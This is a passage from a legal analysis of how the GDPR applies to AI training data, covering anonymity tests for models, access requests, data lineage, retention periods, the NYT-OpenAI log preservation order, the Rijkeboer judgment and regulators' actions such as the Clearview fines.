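In July 2026 the regulators tried to turn the judgment into a working method in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation on the draft ends on 30 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data counts as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record in it, link it to other data about the same person, or infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from it. Data that fails one of these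 criteria needs closer analysis but may still be anonymous.

The criterion on inference matters most for models. Under the EDPB's test, a model fails if someone can prompt it with what they know about a person and obtain new information that derives from that person's data. To distinguish this from a good guess, the EDPB suggests comparing results with and without the person's records. Suppose a model outputs that Odile quarrelled with her landlord. If a second model trained without the forum thread produces the same claim just as readily, the first model's claim did not come from the thread. If only the first model produces it, the information comes from the posts about her.

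Training a large model twice to answer one request would be far too expensive. A developer could make a rougher comparison with an earlier version it trained before scraping the forum, or with a small model. Both would be imperfect controls because the models would also differ in other ways.

The draft also weakens Hamburg's argument about effort. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody has a motive to identify people, and it expects AI agents to make the necessary techniques cheaper. The board generally presumes that people obey the law, but evidence that they are likely to break it can rebut that presumption. A contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition, so a developer could not make its model anonymous by forbidding extraction in its terms of use.

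### Answering a request about a model

The CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. It also accepts that a developer usually cannot list everything a model has memorised about one person, because the effect of each text is spread across the parameters. Article 11 can therefore also apply to the model. The CNIL limits this view to the present state of research and expects developers to do more as the methods improve.

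It recommends starting with the training data if the developer still has it. Once the developer has found Odile's post, it can give the model the first few lines and see whether the model continues with the rest. The developer should also have a set of prompts ready for such requests, and it can ask Odile for prompts that she thinks reveal her data. If the developer no longer has the training data, it can use what it knows about the kinds of data it collected to decide what to try.

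Nolte and colleagues propose much the same approach and suggest repeating the prompts under different conditions. Information that appears repeatedly is more likely to be in the model than a detail that appears once. They also want the developer to explain that it cannot extract everything and that some of the answers may be made up.

If the tests confirm memorisation, the CNIL wants the developer to tell Odile so and send her examples of the output. If they do not, but the developer cannot rule memorisation out, it should tell her that the model may have retained her data. That answer is unsatisfying, but a flat "no" would often be unjustified. If the developer still holds the training data, it should confirm that it used her post for training.

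A chatbot's answer about Odile may also come from outside the model. Many chatbots search the web or a separate database before they reply, so the text she sees could come from the current forum page. The CNIL asks developers to distinguish the model from the system around it, partly because a different company may control the database. To test the model alone, the developer would have to switch off these other sources.

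If the model does contain her data, whether the developer must remove it depends on the harm to her and the cost to the company. The CNIL gives two examples. A developer may in principle refuse to erase a public figure from a general-purpose model when retraining would be very expensive. But if an insurance model reveals the settlement of a person's claim, the developer must propose a solution, even if the person never objected to being in the training set.

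Retraining is the most effective remedy, and a developer can handle several requests in one run. Until then, the developer can filter the model's output. The CNIL prefers filters that block personal data in general to a list of people who have asked for removal, because a list can help outsiders work out who is on it. A list also brings back the problem with removed identifiers, since the developer has to keep Odile's name to stop the model from using it.

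### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

noyb has tested these questions with two complaints about ChatGPT. Others had complained earlier, including the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik in Poland, whose case concerned invented biographical details, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

The first of noyb's complaints, filed in Austria on 29 April 2024, was about the birth date of its founder, Max Schrems. The Star's *ChatGPT faces Austria complaint for ‘uncorrectable errors’* (2024) reports that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date instead of indicating that it did not have the information. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and according to noyb, the company replied that this was impossible. noyb also complained that Schrems could not access the personal data ChatGPT processed about him.

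According to *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's public log of the case, OpenAI sent a further answer to the access request on 22 June 2024, after the complaint, but it still seemed incomplete. The Austrian authority had tried to arrange a settlement in May. In September it decided that the case was not its alone to handle, since OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland. The log's last entry is from 20 January 2025, when the Irish authority passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. noyb still listed the case as pending in December 2025.

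The Hamburg thesis, even if correct, would not defeat this complaint, because the HmbBfDI accepted that people can seek access to a chatbot's output and have it corrected, whatever the model stores. The dispute about the model matters more for the remedy. If the GDPR covers only the output, a reliable filter would be enough, but if it also covers the model, people could argue for retraining.

noyb filed the second complaint in Norway in March 2025 for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no public role. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and to order it to delete the output and adjust the model.

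Some of the correct details could be coincidence, and others could come from memorised text. Holmen could not tell which, and an ordinary search for his name in the training data might not have settled it either. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called him a murderer. noyb objected that the false story might still be in the model. The better answer could have come entirely from the web search, so only a test with search turned off would show whether the model itself had changed. The Norwegian complaint does not appear to have led to a decision either.

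## Recording where training data came from

Holmen's complaint did not establish how ChatGPT got his home town and the number of his children right. To find out, OpenAI would have to trace those details to particular texts in its training set, and those texts to the pages or suppliers they came from. A record of these steps is called data lineage. Five provisions of the GDPR require parts of it, but none requires a developer to follow each text from its origin to the finished model.

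### The gaps in the five provisions

Under Article 14(2)(f), a notice must state "from which source the personal data originate". "Source" could mean the place where the data first appeared or the company that supplied it. A developer that bought a dataset containing Odile's post might name her forum, the seller or both. Recital 61 lets a controller give only general information if it cannot give the origin because it used various sources.

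The Article 29 Working Party read that recital narrowly, in guidance the EDPB has endorsed. It said that combining several sources does not excuse a controller that can still identify the source of a person's data, even if doing so is slow. It added that controllers should build their systems so that they can trace personal data back to its source at any point. This comes close to a general duty to track where data came from, but it is guidance, and the GDPR itself does not state such a duty.

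Article 15(1)(g) is weaker because it covers only "any available information" on the source. A developer that discarded web addresses while cleaning its data can satisfy the provision by truthfully telling Odile that it has no information. In its guidelines on access, the EDPB notes that the amount of available information may change over time. It expects controllers to store the names of actual recipients but does not say the same about sources, so a developer has a clearer duty to record where data went than where it came from.

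If the developer answers that it has no record, it may still reveal a breach of Article 14, because it should have disclosed the source within a month of copying the page. But the developer might have published an accurate list of websites without recording which text came from which site. It would then have a defence under Article 14 and still be unable to tell Odile anything about her post.

The Article 30 register has no entry for sources, and it describes processing activities, such as "training language models", instead of datasets. A scraping firm that works as a processor keeps an even less detailed register, which mainly lists its clients and the kinds of work it does for them. Neither register would normally show a regulator which crawl a model's training data came from.

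For that reason, the wider exemption from the register that the European Parliament approved in November would harm lineage less than it might seem. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, explains that newly exempt companies must meet the limit of 1,000 employees and have either a turnover of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million. Companies that need a data protection officer would generally still have to keep the register. She expects many exempt companies to keep one anyway because they need it to see what they are doing with data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor also consider the register useful for transparency and individual rights, according to the EDPB's *Targeted modifications of the GDPR*.

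Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that corrects, erases or restricts personal data must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It does not have to trace companies that got the data from those recipients. If the controller has made the data public and must erase it, Article 17(2) also requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform others who are processing the data. Neither provision mentions models trained on the data.

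The best remaining legal argument for keeping a full record is the accountability principle in Article 5(2). A developer has to demonstrate that it collected data lawfully, limited it to what it needed and kept it accurate, which is hard without knowing where the data came from. In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB accepts that developers may find it difficult to determine whose data they hold, and that it is not obvious how they can then meet this principle, but it still requires them to do so. As Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) observes, the EDPB does not always adjust its requirements to the limits it acknowledges.

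Under the draft, a developer should map and inventory the data before collecting it and, as far as possible, record when it scraped each item. A regulator could check the inventory and dates, but the EDPB does not expressly require a developer to attach a web address to every text. Moreover, the developer is accountable to the regulator, so a breach might lead to a fine without Odile getting an answer.

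### The source list in the EDPB's draft

When a developer relies on a public notice because it cannot reasonably inform people individually, paragraph 30 of the draft sets out what it should disclose about its sources:

- a precise indication of the sources, and whether they are publicly accessible;
- the crawler's characteristics, if the data came from crawling or scraping;
- a complete list of sources or, if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, a list as complete as possible;
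- for an incomplete list, the types of sources missing from it and the reasons for leaving them out.

The EDPB presents these items as part of the duty under Article 14. The draft does not define "characteristics", but the crawler's name would be an obvious one to include. Crawlers usually send their name to the websites they visit, so the operator of Odile's forum could look for it in the server logs.

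Paragraphs 31 and 32 describe good practice, which developers can ignore without breaching the GDPR:

- domain names and full web addresses, where possible, in a searchable format;
- the date or period of collection;
- for a dataset that someone else scraped, a means of contacting that organisation, preferably a direct link to its website;
- a clear explanation of the conditions under which it collected the data.

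The items that would help Odile most are in this second group. She could search a list of addresses to find out whether the developer copied her page, whereas a list of domains would show only that it copied something from her forum.

The boundary between the groups also gives developers some leeway. A company that took all its web text from Common Crawl's public archive could list Common Crawl as its only source, though that entry would cover billions of pages. The EDPB's demand for a precise indication suggests that it wants more detail, but its recommendation to link to the original scraper suggests that a supplier can count as a source. The EDPB should clarify in the final version whether naming the supplier is enough.

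The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) thinks a generic AI privacy notice is unlikely to be enough under the draft. Another firm, Reed Smith (2026), does not expect a final version before the end of 2026. Until then, a developer that lists its sources only as "publicly available websites" is taking a risk, but no binding rule sets how long the list must be.

A full list of web addresses could create a privacy problem. Some addresses contain people's names, and a list of pages from a forum about an illness could help a stranger find the people who wrote there. A developer could avoid much of this by letting people check an address they already have but not browse the list.

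### Odile's post along a chain

Suppose a public crawl copies Odile's forum. A research group filters the crawl into a cleaner dataset, which a developer uses to train a language model. A start-up then fine-tunes the model into a chatbot that advises tenants.

| Step | Controller | Record likely to exist | Where the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | The forum's operator | The post, Odile's account and, for a time, a log of the crawler's visit | The operator deletes the log and no longer knows who copied the page |
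| Public crawl | The organisation that runs the crawl | The page, its address and the time of copying | People download the archive without giving their names |
| Filtered dataset | The research group | The cleaned text, often with its address and crawl date | The group keeps one copy of a repeated text and drops the other addresses |
| Training set | The developer | The datasets it mixed, their versions and their proportions | The developer converts the text into tokens and leaves the addresses behind |
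| Fine-tuned model | The start-up, for its own training data and any personal data in the model | The name of the original model and the start-up's own data | The start-up receives the weights without a list of the texts behind them |

The table assumes that the GDPR applies to every organisation in the chain and that each decides for itself what to do with the data. It is debatable whether the GDPR applies to a crawl operator based outside Europe.

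The early steps of building a training dataset can preserve a record of where each text came from. Common Crawl stores the address and time of each capture. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a training dataset of 15 trillion tokens filtered from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Each entry in the dataset includes the text's web address, crawl date and source snapshot. Keeping these records through heavy filtering is therefore technically feasible, even at a very large scale.

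Removing duplicates can still make the record misleading. If another website had copied Odile's post and the research group kept only that copy, the dataset would list the other website as the source. That would be accurate for the copy, but a search for the address of Odile's forum would miss the post.

The developer can lose more information about sources when it prepares the text for training. It usually joins many short texts into long sequences of tokens, and training does not require their web addresses. The developer could expand the index of web addresses that the CNIL suggests into a table that gives each text an identification number and links it to its address and dataset versions. The developer would then know which datasets contained Odile's post and which models it trained on them. The GDPR does not expressly require such a table.

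Suppose the tenants' chatbot repeats one of Odile's sentences and she wants to know how it got there. She asks the start-up, which names the developer. The developer names the dataset, the research group names the crawl, and the crawl operator confirms that it copied her forum. If each of the four takes the full month, she needs four months, or a year if each extends the deadline by two months. The search fails if any of them has no record. If each independently had an 80% chance of having kept the record she needs, her chance of completing the search would be about 41%.

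Deletion requests have to go the other way, from the forum to everyone who holds a copy of the page, and they face worse obstacles. The forum's operator may not know who copied the page, and the crawl operator does not know who downloaded the archive. Even if the crawl operator deletes its copy, the research group's copy remains unless someone tells the group or the group rebuilds the dataset. Odile's most direct option would be to contact every organisation herself, but she would first have to find them all.

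### The organisations outside the draft

The EDPB's draft does not address the role of organisations that scrape data and share it without intending to train models themselves. The crawl operator in Odile's chain is one. The research group prepares its dataset specifically for training, but it might also be one if the exclusion extends to those who filter pages that someone else scraped.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objected to this gap in its comments of 30 October 2026. It argued that data brokers build huge scraped datasets and sell them for many purposes, so if the draft leaves brokers out, nobody applies its advice on what to do before scraping, such as setting limits on the data and assessing the risks.

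The exclusion does not exempt brokers from the GDPR. The developer also has duties, and the EDPB expects it to consider which datasets it uses when assessing whether its processing is lawful. But the developer receives the data after someone else has chosen the sites and perhaps discarded the addresses. Although it can reject a badly documented dataset, it cannot recreate the missing records. EPIC's objection is persuasive on lineage because the first organisation to copy a page can record its origin most easily.

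Customers may also put pressure on developers. As Alston & Bird point out, the EDPB has warned that companies using other firms' models may face enforcement if they fail to assess whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. The start-up therefore has a reason to ask the developer about its sources before building a product on the model, though a small customer may have little power to insist on a detailed answer.

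### What engineers record

Engineers need data lineage to reproduce a model, find the cause of an error or remove a faulty dataset from the next training run, purposes that have little to do with Odile. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. The document also covers whether the people in the data were notified and could withdraw their consent.

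| Item | A good engineering record | The closest duty in the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The site or dataset, with a date | The source in a notice; any available information on request |
| Licence | The terms on which others may reuse the material | None |
| Transformations | Each filter or change, with the code that made it | Evidence that the controller complied with the basic principles |
| Versions | Which version of a dataset trained which model | No express duty |
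| People | How the creators treated the people in the dataset as a group | Access to one person's own data, with the details of its use |

If the forum's operator licensed its posts to a developer for a fee, the developer would still need a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as a legitimate interest, to process the personal data in Odile's post. Having a legal basis under the GDPR also does not give anyone permission to copy a text protected by copyright.

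The two kinds of record also differ in scale. A datasheet describes the dataset as a whole, so even an excellent one can be useless for answering an individual request. A controller might answer Odile properly by giving her only her post and its address, but an engineer would learn almost nothing about the dataset from them. The table of identification numbers described above would serve both purposes, so a controller need not build a second system to comply with individual requests.

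### Audits of dataset provenance

*A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets and compared the findings with the information on popular dataset-hosting websites. The websites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than 50% of the licences they did list were wrong.

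A wider audit by Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video*, covered nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. The auditors traced datasets back to their source material. Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. A developer that read only the final dataset's licence would often have missed a restriction on the source material.

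These audits examined licences, so their figures do not apply directly to personal data. A crawler saves web addresses automatically, while someone has to read and enter the terms of a licence, so datasets may retain addresses more often than licence terms. The audits also covered public datasets, so they cannot show whether large developers' private records are better or worse.

It still matters under the GDPR if restrictions are lost when data is passed on. In one of the EDPB's examples, a platform blocks scrapers and tells its users it does not allow AI training on their data. The EDPB concludes that those users cannot reasonably expect anyone to scrape their data for that purpose, which counts against a developer relying on legitimate interest. If Odile's forum had such a policy and the research group did not pass it on, the developer would weigh her interests without knowing one of the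 most relevant facts.

### Tracing an output back to a text

Where the records are missing, a developer can sometimes work backwards from what its model produces. Liu, Blanton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built a tool for this, described in *OLMoTrace* (2025). It finds the longer and more distinctive passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the user the documents that contain them. It searches several trillion tokens within seconds, using an index prepared in advance.

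If the tenants' chatbot ran on a model with such a tool, Odile could enter the chatbot's answer and perhaps see her own post. But the tool would miss a paraphrase and would find many irrelevant pages for a common phrase such as "my landlord refused to pay". The researchers also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's answer. The model might have learned the same words from another page or produced them without relying on any single text.

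Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that influence directly in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimating how much individual training texts affected the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters. They searched a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens by comparing how the answer and each text would change the model's parameters. Their method was the best at finding texts that influenced an answer, but an older method, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query, was better at finding texts that stated the relevant fact.

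This difference affects what a developer should tell people. If Holmen wanted to know where his home town appeared in the training data, a word search would probably serve him better. If he wanted to know why the model had called him a murderer, he would need an estimate of influence, which might identify texts that don't mention him, such as news reports about other men whose details the model had combined with his.

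Neither method satisfies Article 15(1)(g) by itself, because a matching page may not be the page the developer copied. But if the developer can search its corpus in seconds and each text still has an address attached, it could hardly claim that information about the source is unavailable. This argument assumes the developer still has the corpus when Odile's request arrives.

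## How long training data is kept

A developer that has deleted its corpus may be able to tell Odile truthfully that it holds no copy of her forum post. The GDPR often requires that deletion. Article 5(1)(e), the storage limitation principle, requires a controller to delete or anonymise personal data once it no longer needs the data for its purposes, unless the exception for archiving, research and statistics applies.

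Controllers have a separate duty to disclose the storage period, or the criteria for setting it, both in notices (Articles 13(2)(a) and 14(2)(a)) and in answers to access requests (Article 15(1)(d)).

European data-protection law requires companies to limit how long they keep personal data and to disclose the period, and a company can comply with one rule while breaking the other. A developer that announces it will keep every scraped page for 50 years has disclosed a period but would struggle to justify it. Deleting the pages after three months without telling people would limit storage but break the notice duty. The Article 29 Working Party considered it insufficient to promise to keep data for as long as legitimate purposes require. A useful criterion would be "twelve months after we release the model trained on this dataset", because someone whose data was collected could work out a date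 from it.

Regulators sometimes raise retention periods before anyone complains. The law firm Arthur Cox reports in its summary of the Irish Data Protection Commission's work in 2025 that the regulator had concerns about transparency and retention periods in a chatbot run by the online marketplace Etsy. Etsy then changed its privacy policy to mention retention periods explicitly.

### The corpus, the conversations and the model

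Odile's words may be in the raw crawl, the cleaned training set and the trained model. If she uses the company's chatbot, they may also be in stored conversations. The developer needs each for a different length of time, so a single retention period for "training data" is rarely accurate.

Developers should usually delete the raw crawl first. CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) tells developers that scrape the web to delete irrelevant data immediately after collection, or as soon as they identify it. Once a developer has a cleaned version, it needs the raw pages mainly to clean them again with better filters. That can justify keeping pages it might still use, but hardly the whole crawl.

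For the cleaned training set, the CNIL distinguishes the development phase from what comes later. Development includes building the dataset, training the model and testing the finished product, and can take from a few weeks to several months, or longer if the model learns continuously. The developer should set the retention period for this phase in advance and justify it, for instance by citing its experience with earlier projects. The period also applies to copies, such as a sample that an engineer has exported to examine.

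When development ends, the developer should in principle delete the data. It may keep some for maintenance, such as auditing the model for bias, if documentation or general statistics about the data would not be enough. It must then select what it needs, store it separately from the training data and restrict access to it. The CNIL accepts that maintenance can last several years if the storage carries little risk to people. Using the data to improve the product is a further purpose, so the developer needs a legal basis for it and must inform people.

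The CNIL expects developers to justify keeping data for several years after collection, though it sets no maximum period. It also rules out extending the period indefinitely by adding new phases. This matters for companies that train one model after another on much the same corpus, because each new model can seem like a new reason to keep Odile's post. The developer should ask each time whether it still needs the old copy or could scrape the web again. A new crawl would at least leave out her post if she had since deleted it.

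Conversations are easier to manage because the company knows when it collected them and usually which account they came from. But it may need the same conversation for both the user's chat history and training, and one purpose can end before the other.

The trained model often outlasts the data behind it. If the model contains personal data that it has memorised, the CNIL expects the developer to state the model's retention period, or the criteria for it, when someone asks. "Until we withdraw the model" would be a usable criterion for a model that runs only on the company's servers. If the company has published the weights, it can delete only its own copy.

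Deleting the corpus can also rule out retraining. The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) treats retraining as the default remedy only if the developer still holds the training data. Otherwise, output filters may be the only option left. Even so, the CNIL does not require a developer that cannot identify the people in its data to keep the data in case someone asks for retraining.

### What developers tell their users

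Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) extended retention to five years for people who let the company train on their data. The previous period was 30 days, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. The longer period applies only to new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to accept the terms and choose whether to allow training.

Anthropic says it removes deleted conversations from its back-end storage within 30 days. If the user allows training, however, it may keep the data "in a de-identified format" in its training pipelines for up to five years. The text of a chat may still identify its writer without the account details, in which case the GDPR would still apply.

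The five-year period also covers feedback on the model's answers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. An older version of Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* set a longer period of ten years for feedback, along with two years for prompts flagged by the company's safety systems and seven years for the resulting safety scores. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be kept for 30 days on every platform, to support its safety work.

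These figures are specific enough for users to understand, but they do not show that Anthropic needs the data for that long. Under the CNIL's guidance, the company would have to justify the five years based on its training and maintenance needs. It would have to do so even with the user's permission to train, because storage limitation applies whatever the legal basis.

How long OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations depends mainly on the user. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it stores past conversations unless users indicate otherwise, and that it then had tens of billions of them. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI promises to delete a chat permanently within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless it must keep the chat for legal or security reasons. It also removes the inputs and outputs of business customers who build on its models from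 its logs after 30 days, with a similar legal exception. The statement sets no end date for chats that users never delete, and no separate period for chats that OpenAI has already used in training.

None of these periods covers scraped web pages. Anthropic's five-year period applies to chats, coding sessions and feedback, and OpenAI's list covers ChatGPT and its service for business customers. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who do not use its products. Odile can learn from the published figures how long a company keeps what she types into its chatbot, but not how long it keeps her forum post. The developer's notice should include that period too.

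### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

In 2025, a US court order overrode OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other news organisations later joined the litigation (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of whether it had given users copies of their articles.

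The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. In January 2025 she asked the company whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say it would do so without a court order. On 13 May she ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

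Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider the order and explained her concern. Someone might have used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and deleted the chats. The conversations OpenAI still had would then give a misleading picture of how people used the product. OpenAI replied that this was speculation, that the publishers had produced no evidence of such deletions, and that complying would take months of engineering work. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

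The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business use of OpenAI's API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing any of their data. European users had no general exemption at this stage. A person in France who deleted a chat on 20 May could have expected it to be gone by about 19 June, but OpenAI had to keep it for at least three more months.

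In its public statement, OpenAI raised the question of whether the order violated the GDPR but left it open, answering that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. Article 17(3)(e) of the GDPR allows a controller to refuse erasure where it needs the data for legal claims, but the controller still needs a legal basis for storing the data. An American court order does not by itself create a "legal obligation" under Article 6, which recognises only obligations under EU law or the law of an EU member state. OpenAI would probably have had to rely on its legitimate interest in complying with the court and defending itself.

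On 9 October 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the parties' agreement to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve logs. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

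One exception applied to both past and future logs. OpenAI agreed to preserve logs from accounts associated with almost 90 web domains listed by the publishers, wherever the requests came from. Several of the domains end in .es or .co.uk, so the exception may well cover some European users. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the other remaining data, from April to September 2025.

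The dispute over giving the logs to the publishers was separate from the one over preserving them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 the court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified conversations. These dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so they all predate the preservation order. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary* (2026)).

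The publishers asked for sanctions in July 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes their allegations that OpenAI deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their content. If OpenAI had such tools, that could also matter for access requests, because the tools could probably find a sentence that Odile supplied. OpenAI's statement in the Irish case that no index linked its training data to particular people could still be true, since a tool that finds a newspaper article might not find everything about one person.

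### What Rotterdam had deleted

Whereas the publishers wanted evidence from other people's conversations, Mr Rijkeboer, in an older European case, wanted records of what had happened to his own data. He had moved away from Rotterdam and wanted to know who had received his former address from the city. On 26 October 2005 he asked to be told of every disclosure of his data to third parties in the previous two years, including the recipients' names and what the city had told them.

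The city gave Rijkeboer information for only one year. Its system had automatically erased the older records, as Dutch law allowed, although the city kept basic data such as names and addresses for much longer. He won in the local court, but the city appealed to the Dutch Council of State, which asked the European Court of Justice whether the one-year limit was compatible with the Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor.

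The city and four governments, including the Dutch and British ones, argued that the right of access covered only the present. They said a person could not access records that the authorities had lawfully erased. The Commission and Greece argued that the right also covered the past, but disagreed about how far back it went.

In *Rotterdam v Rijkeboer* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that the right to know had to cover the past. Otherwise, people could not effectively have unlawful or incorrect data corrected or erased, object to its use, or claim compensation for damage. The city could not rely on other provisions that already required controllers to tell people who receives their data, because those duties were separate from a person's right to ask.

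The court required each member state to limit how long authorities had to keep the records, with a period that fairly balanced the person's interest against the burden of storage. Relevant factors included the time limits for lawsuits, the sensitivity of the data, how long the controller kept the basic data and the number of recipients. If there were many recipients or frequent disclosures, keeping every record for as long as the basic data could be an excessive burden.

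On these facts, one year was too short unless longer storage would be an excessive burden, which the Dutch court had to check. The court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judgment, had pointed out that deletion usually protects people but can also harm them by erasing the record of how someone used their data.

The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 7 May 2009, C-553/07, Rijkeboer* applies the court's reasoning to the GDPR. Too short a storage period may make the right of access impossible to use, but the right does not justify keeping data without limit. The GDPR mostly leaves the choice of period to the controller, so a developer must now strike much of the balance that the court assigned to member states.

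The Rijkeboer judgment helps Odile most while the developer still holds her post. The developer should not delete its record of who received the post long before it deletes the post. If it has deleted the corpus and the model is anonymous, her case is much less like Rijkeboer's, because the city had kept Rijkeboer's address. If the model has memorised her post, she can argue that the developer still holds the basic data and should keep the related records for a fair part of the model's life.

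### Keeping evidence without keeping the corpus

Suppose the developer copied Odile's post in 2023, trained a model on it and deleted the corpus in 2024. The stored copy can no longer leak, but if Odile asks in 2026, the developer may be unable to tell whether it used her post. Rijkeboer's case concerned records about data, which suggests that the developer could delete the texts and keep a smaller record of them.

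| What the developer keeps | What it could tell Odile in 2026 | What it could not tell her or do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address and copying date of each page, linked to the dataset version | It copied her page and used it in a particular dataset | Show her the text as it was in 2023 | Addresses can contain names or reveal a sensitive subject |
| A hash of each text | The text she has supplied was in the dataset | Recognise a version that differs from hers | People can test guesses about what the dataset contained |
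| A restricted archive of the texts | What it copied and used | Little, if the archive is complete and searchable | Leaks, new uses and court orders |

A source list is the simplest option and would answer her first question. But like the corpus, it can contain personal data and needs its own retention period. The CNIL warns that such metadata can help an attacker identify people, and wants developers who keep it to answer requests to secure it carefully.

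A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same code, and nobody can simply turn the code back into the text. If Odile sent a saved copy of her post, the developer could calculate its hash and look for a match. At 32 bytes each, hashes for ten billion pages would take 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

The method fails if a single comma is different. The developer could standardise the spelling and punctuation first and calculate a hash for each sentence, but that would make the list much longer. Her landlord could not use the method because he does not know what she wrote. Hashes are not always anonymous. Someone with access to the list could work out a short item, such as a telephone number, by hashing every possible number until one matched.

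Odile would also have to trust that the developer had not changed the list. The developer could reassure her by publishing one hash of the whole list when it trained the model. An auditor could later recalculate the hash to detect any change, without the developer publishing the list itself.

An archive provides the best evidence and is the only one of these options that would let the developer retrain the model without her post. It also keeps nearly all the risk that deletion would remove. The dispute over ChatGPT logs shows that a company cannot always control who obtains data it has stored, even if it meant to use the data only for audits. An archive is therefore easier to justify for a limited period after training, with access for a few staff, than for as long as the model is in use.

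For ordinary public web pages, a developer could reasonably keep the source list longer than the texts, perhaps for as long as it offers the model. Keeping the list would be a small burden next to the cost of training, so the developer would find it hard to use the excessive-burden argument from Rijkeboer's case. The case for a long period is weaker for sensitive sites, such as a forum about an illness. Keeping the list at all would go further than the CNIL requires.

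Odile can also ask the developer not to delete her post yet. Under Article 18(1)(c) of the GDPR, a person can have the use of their data restricted when the controller no longer needs it but the person needs it for a legal claim. The developer would then have to keep her post, but could generally use it only for legal claims or with her consent. She has to ask before the developer deletes the corpus, and she can only know how long she has if the developer has told her its retention period.

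## What regulators have done about AI developers

When an AI developer neglects its duties on notice, access or retention, a regulator can investigate and issue a formal decision with findings, orders and usually a fine. It can also persuade the developer to change its plans without deciding whether the developer has broken the law. European regulators have done both, and the public has learned quite different things from each.

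How regulators have treated AI developers has depended a good deal on whether and where the company has a European headquarters. Clearview AI, OpenAI and DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU when regulators took up their cases, so they had no lead authority and any national regulator could act against them. Meta, X and LinkedIn run their European businesses from Dublin, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission mostly negotiated with them.

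### Clearview AI's face database

Clearview, an American company, copies photographs from public web pages and social media, converts each face into a numerical code and lets police forces search for a person by uploading a picture. It uses the database for search, not to train a chatbot, but built it much as AI developers build their training sets, by scraping pages about people who had never heard of the company. The database held more than 30 billion photographs when the Dutch data-protection authority announced its fine against Clearview in 2024.

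Matthias Marx, who lives in Hamburg, learned that Clearview had photographs of him when the company answered an access request he sent in 2020. He complained to the city's data-protection authority, which ordered Clearview to delete the code representing his face. Privacy groups then helped people in other countries send requests and file complaints, and five authorities eventually fined the company.

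| Authority | Fine | Main findings on notice, access and retention |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, February 2022 | €20 million | Clearview did not properly inform people and set no storage period |
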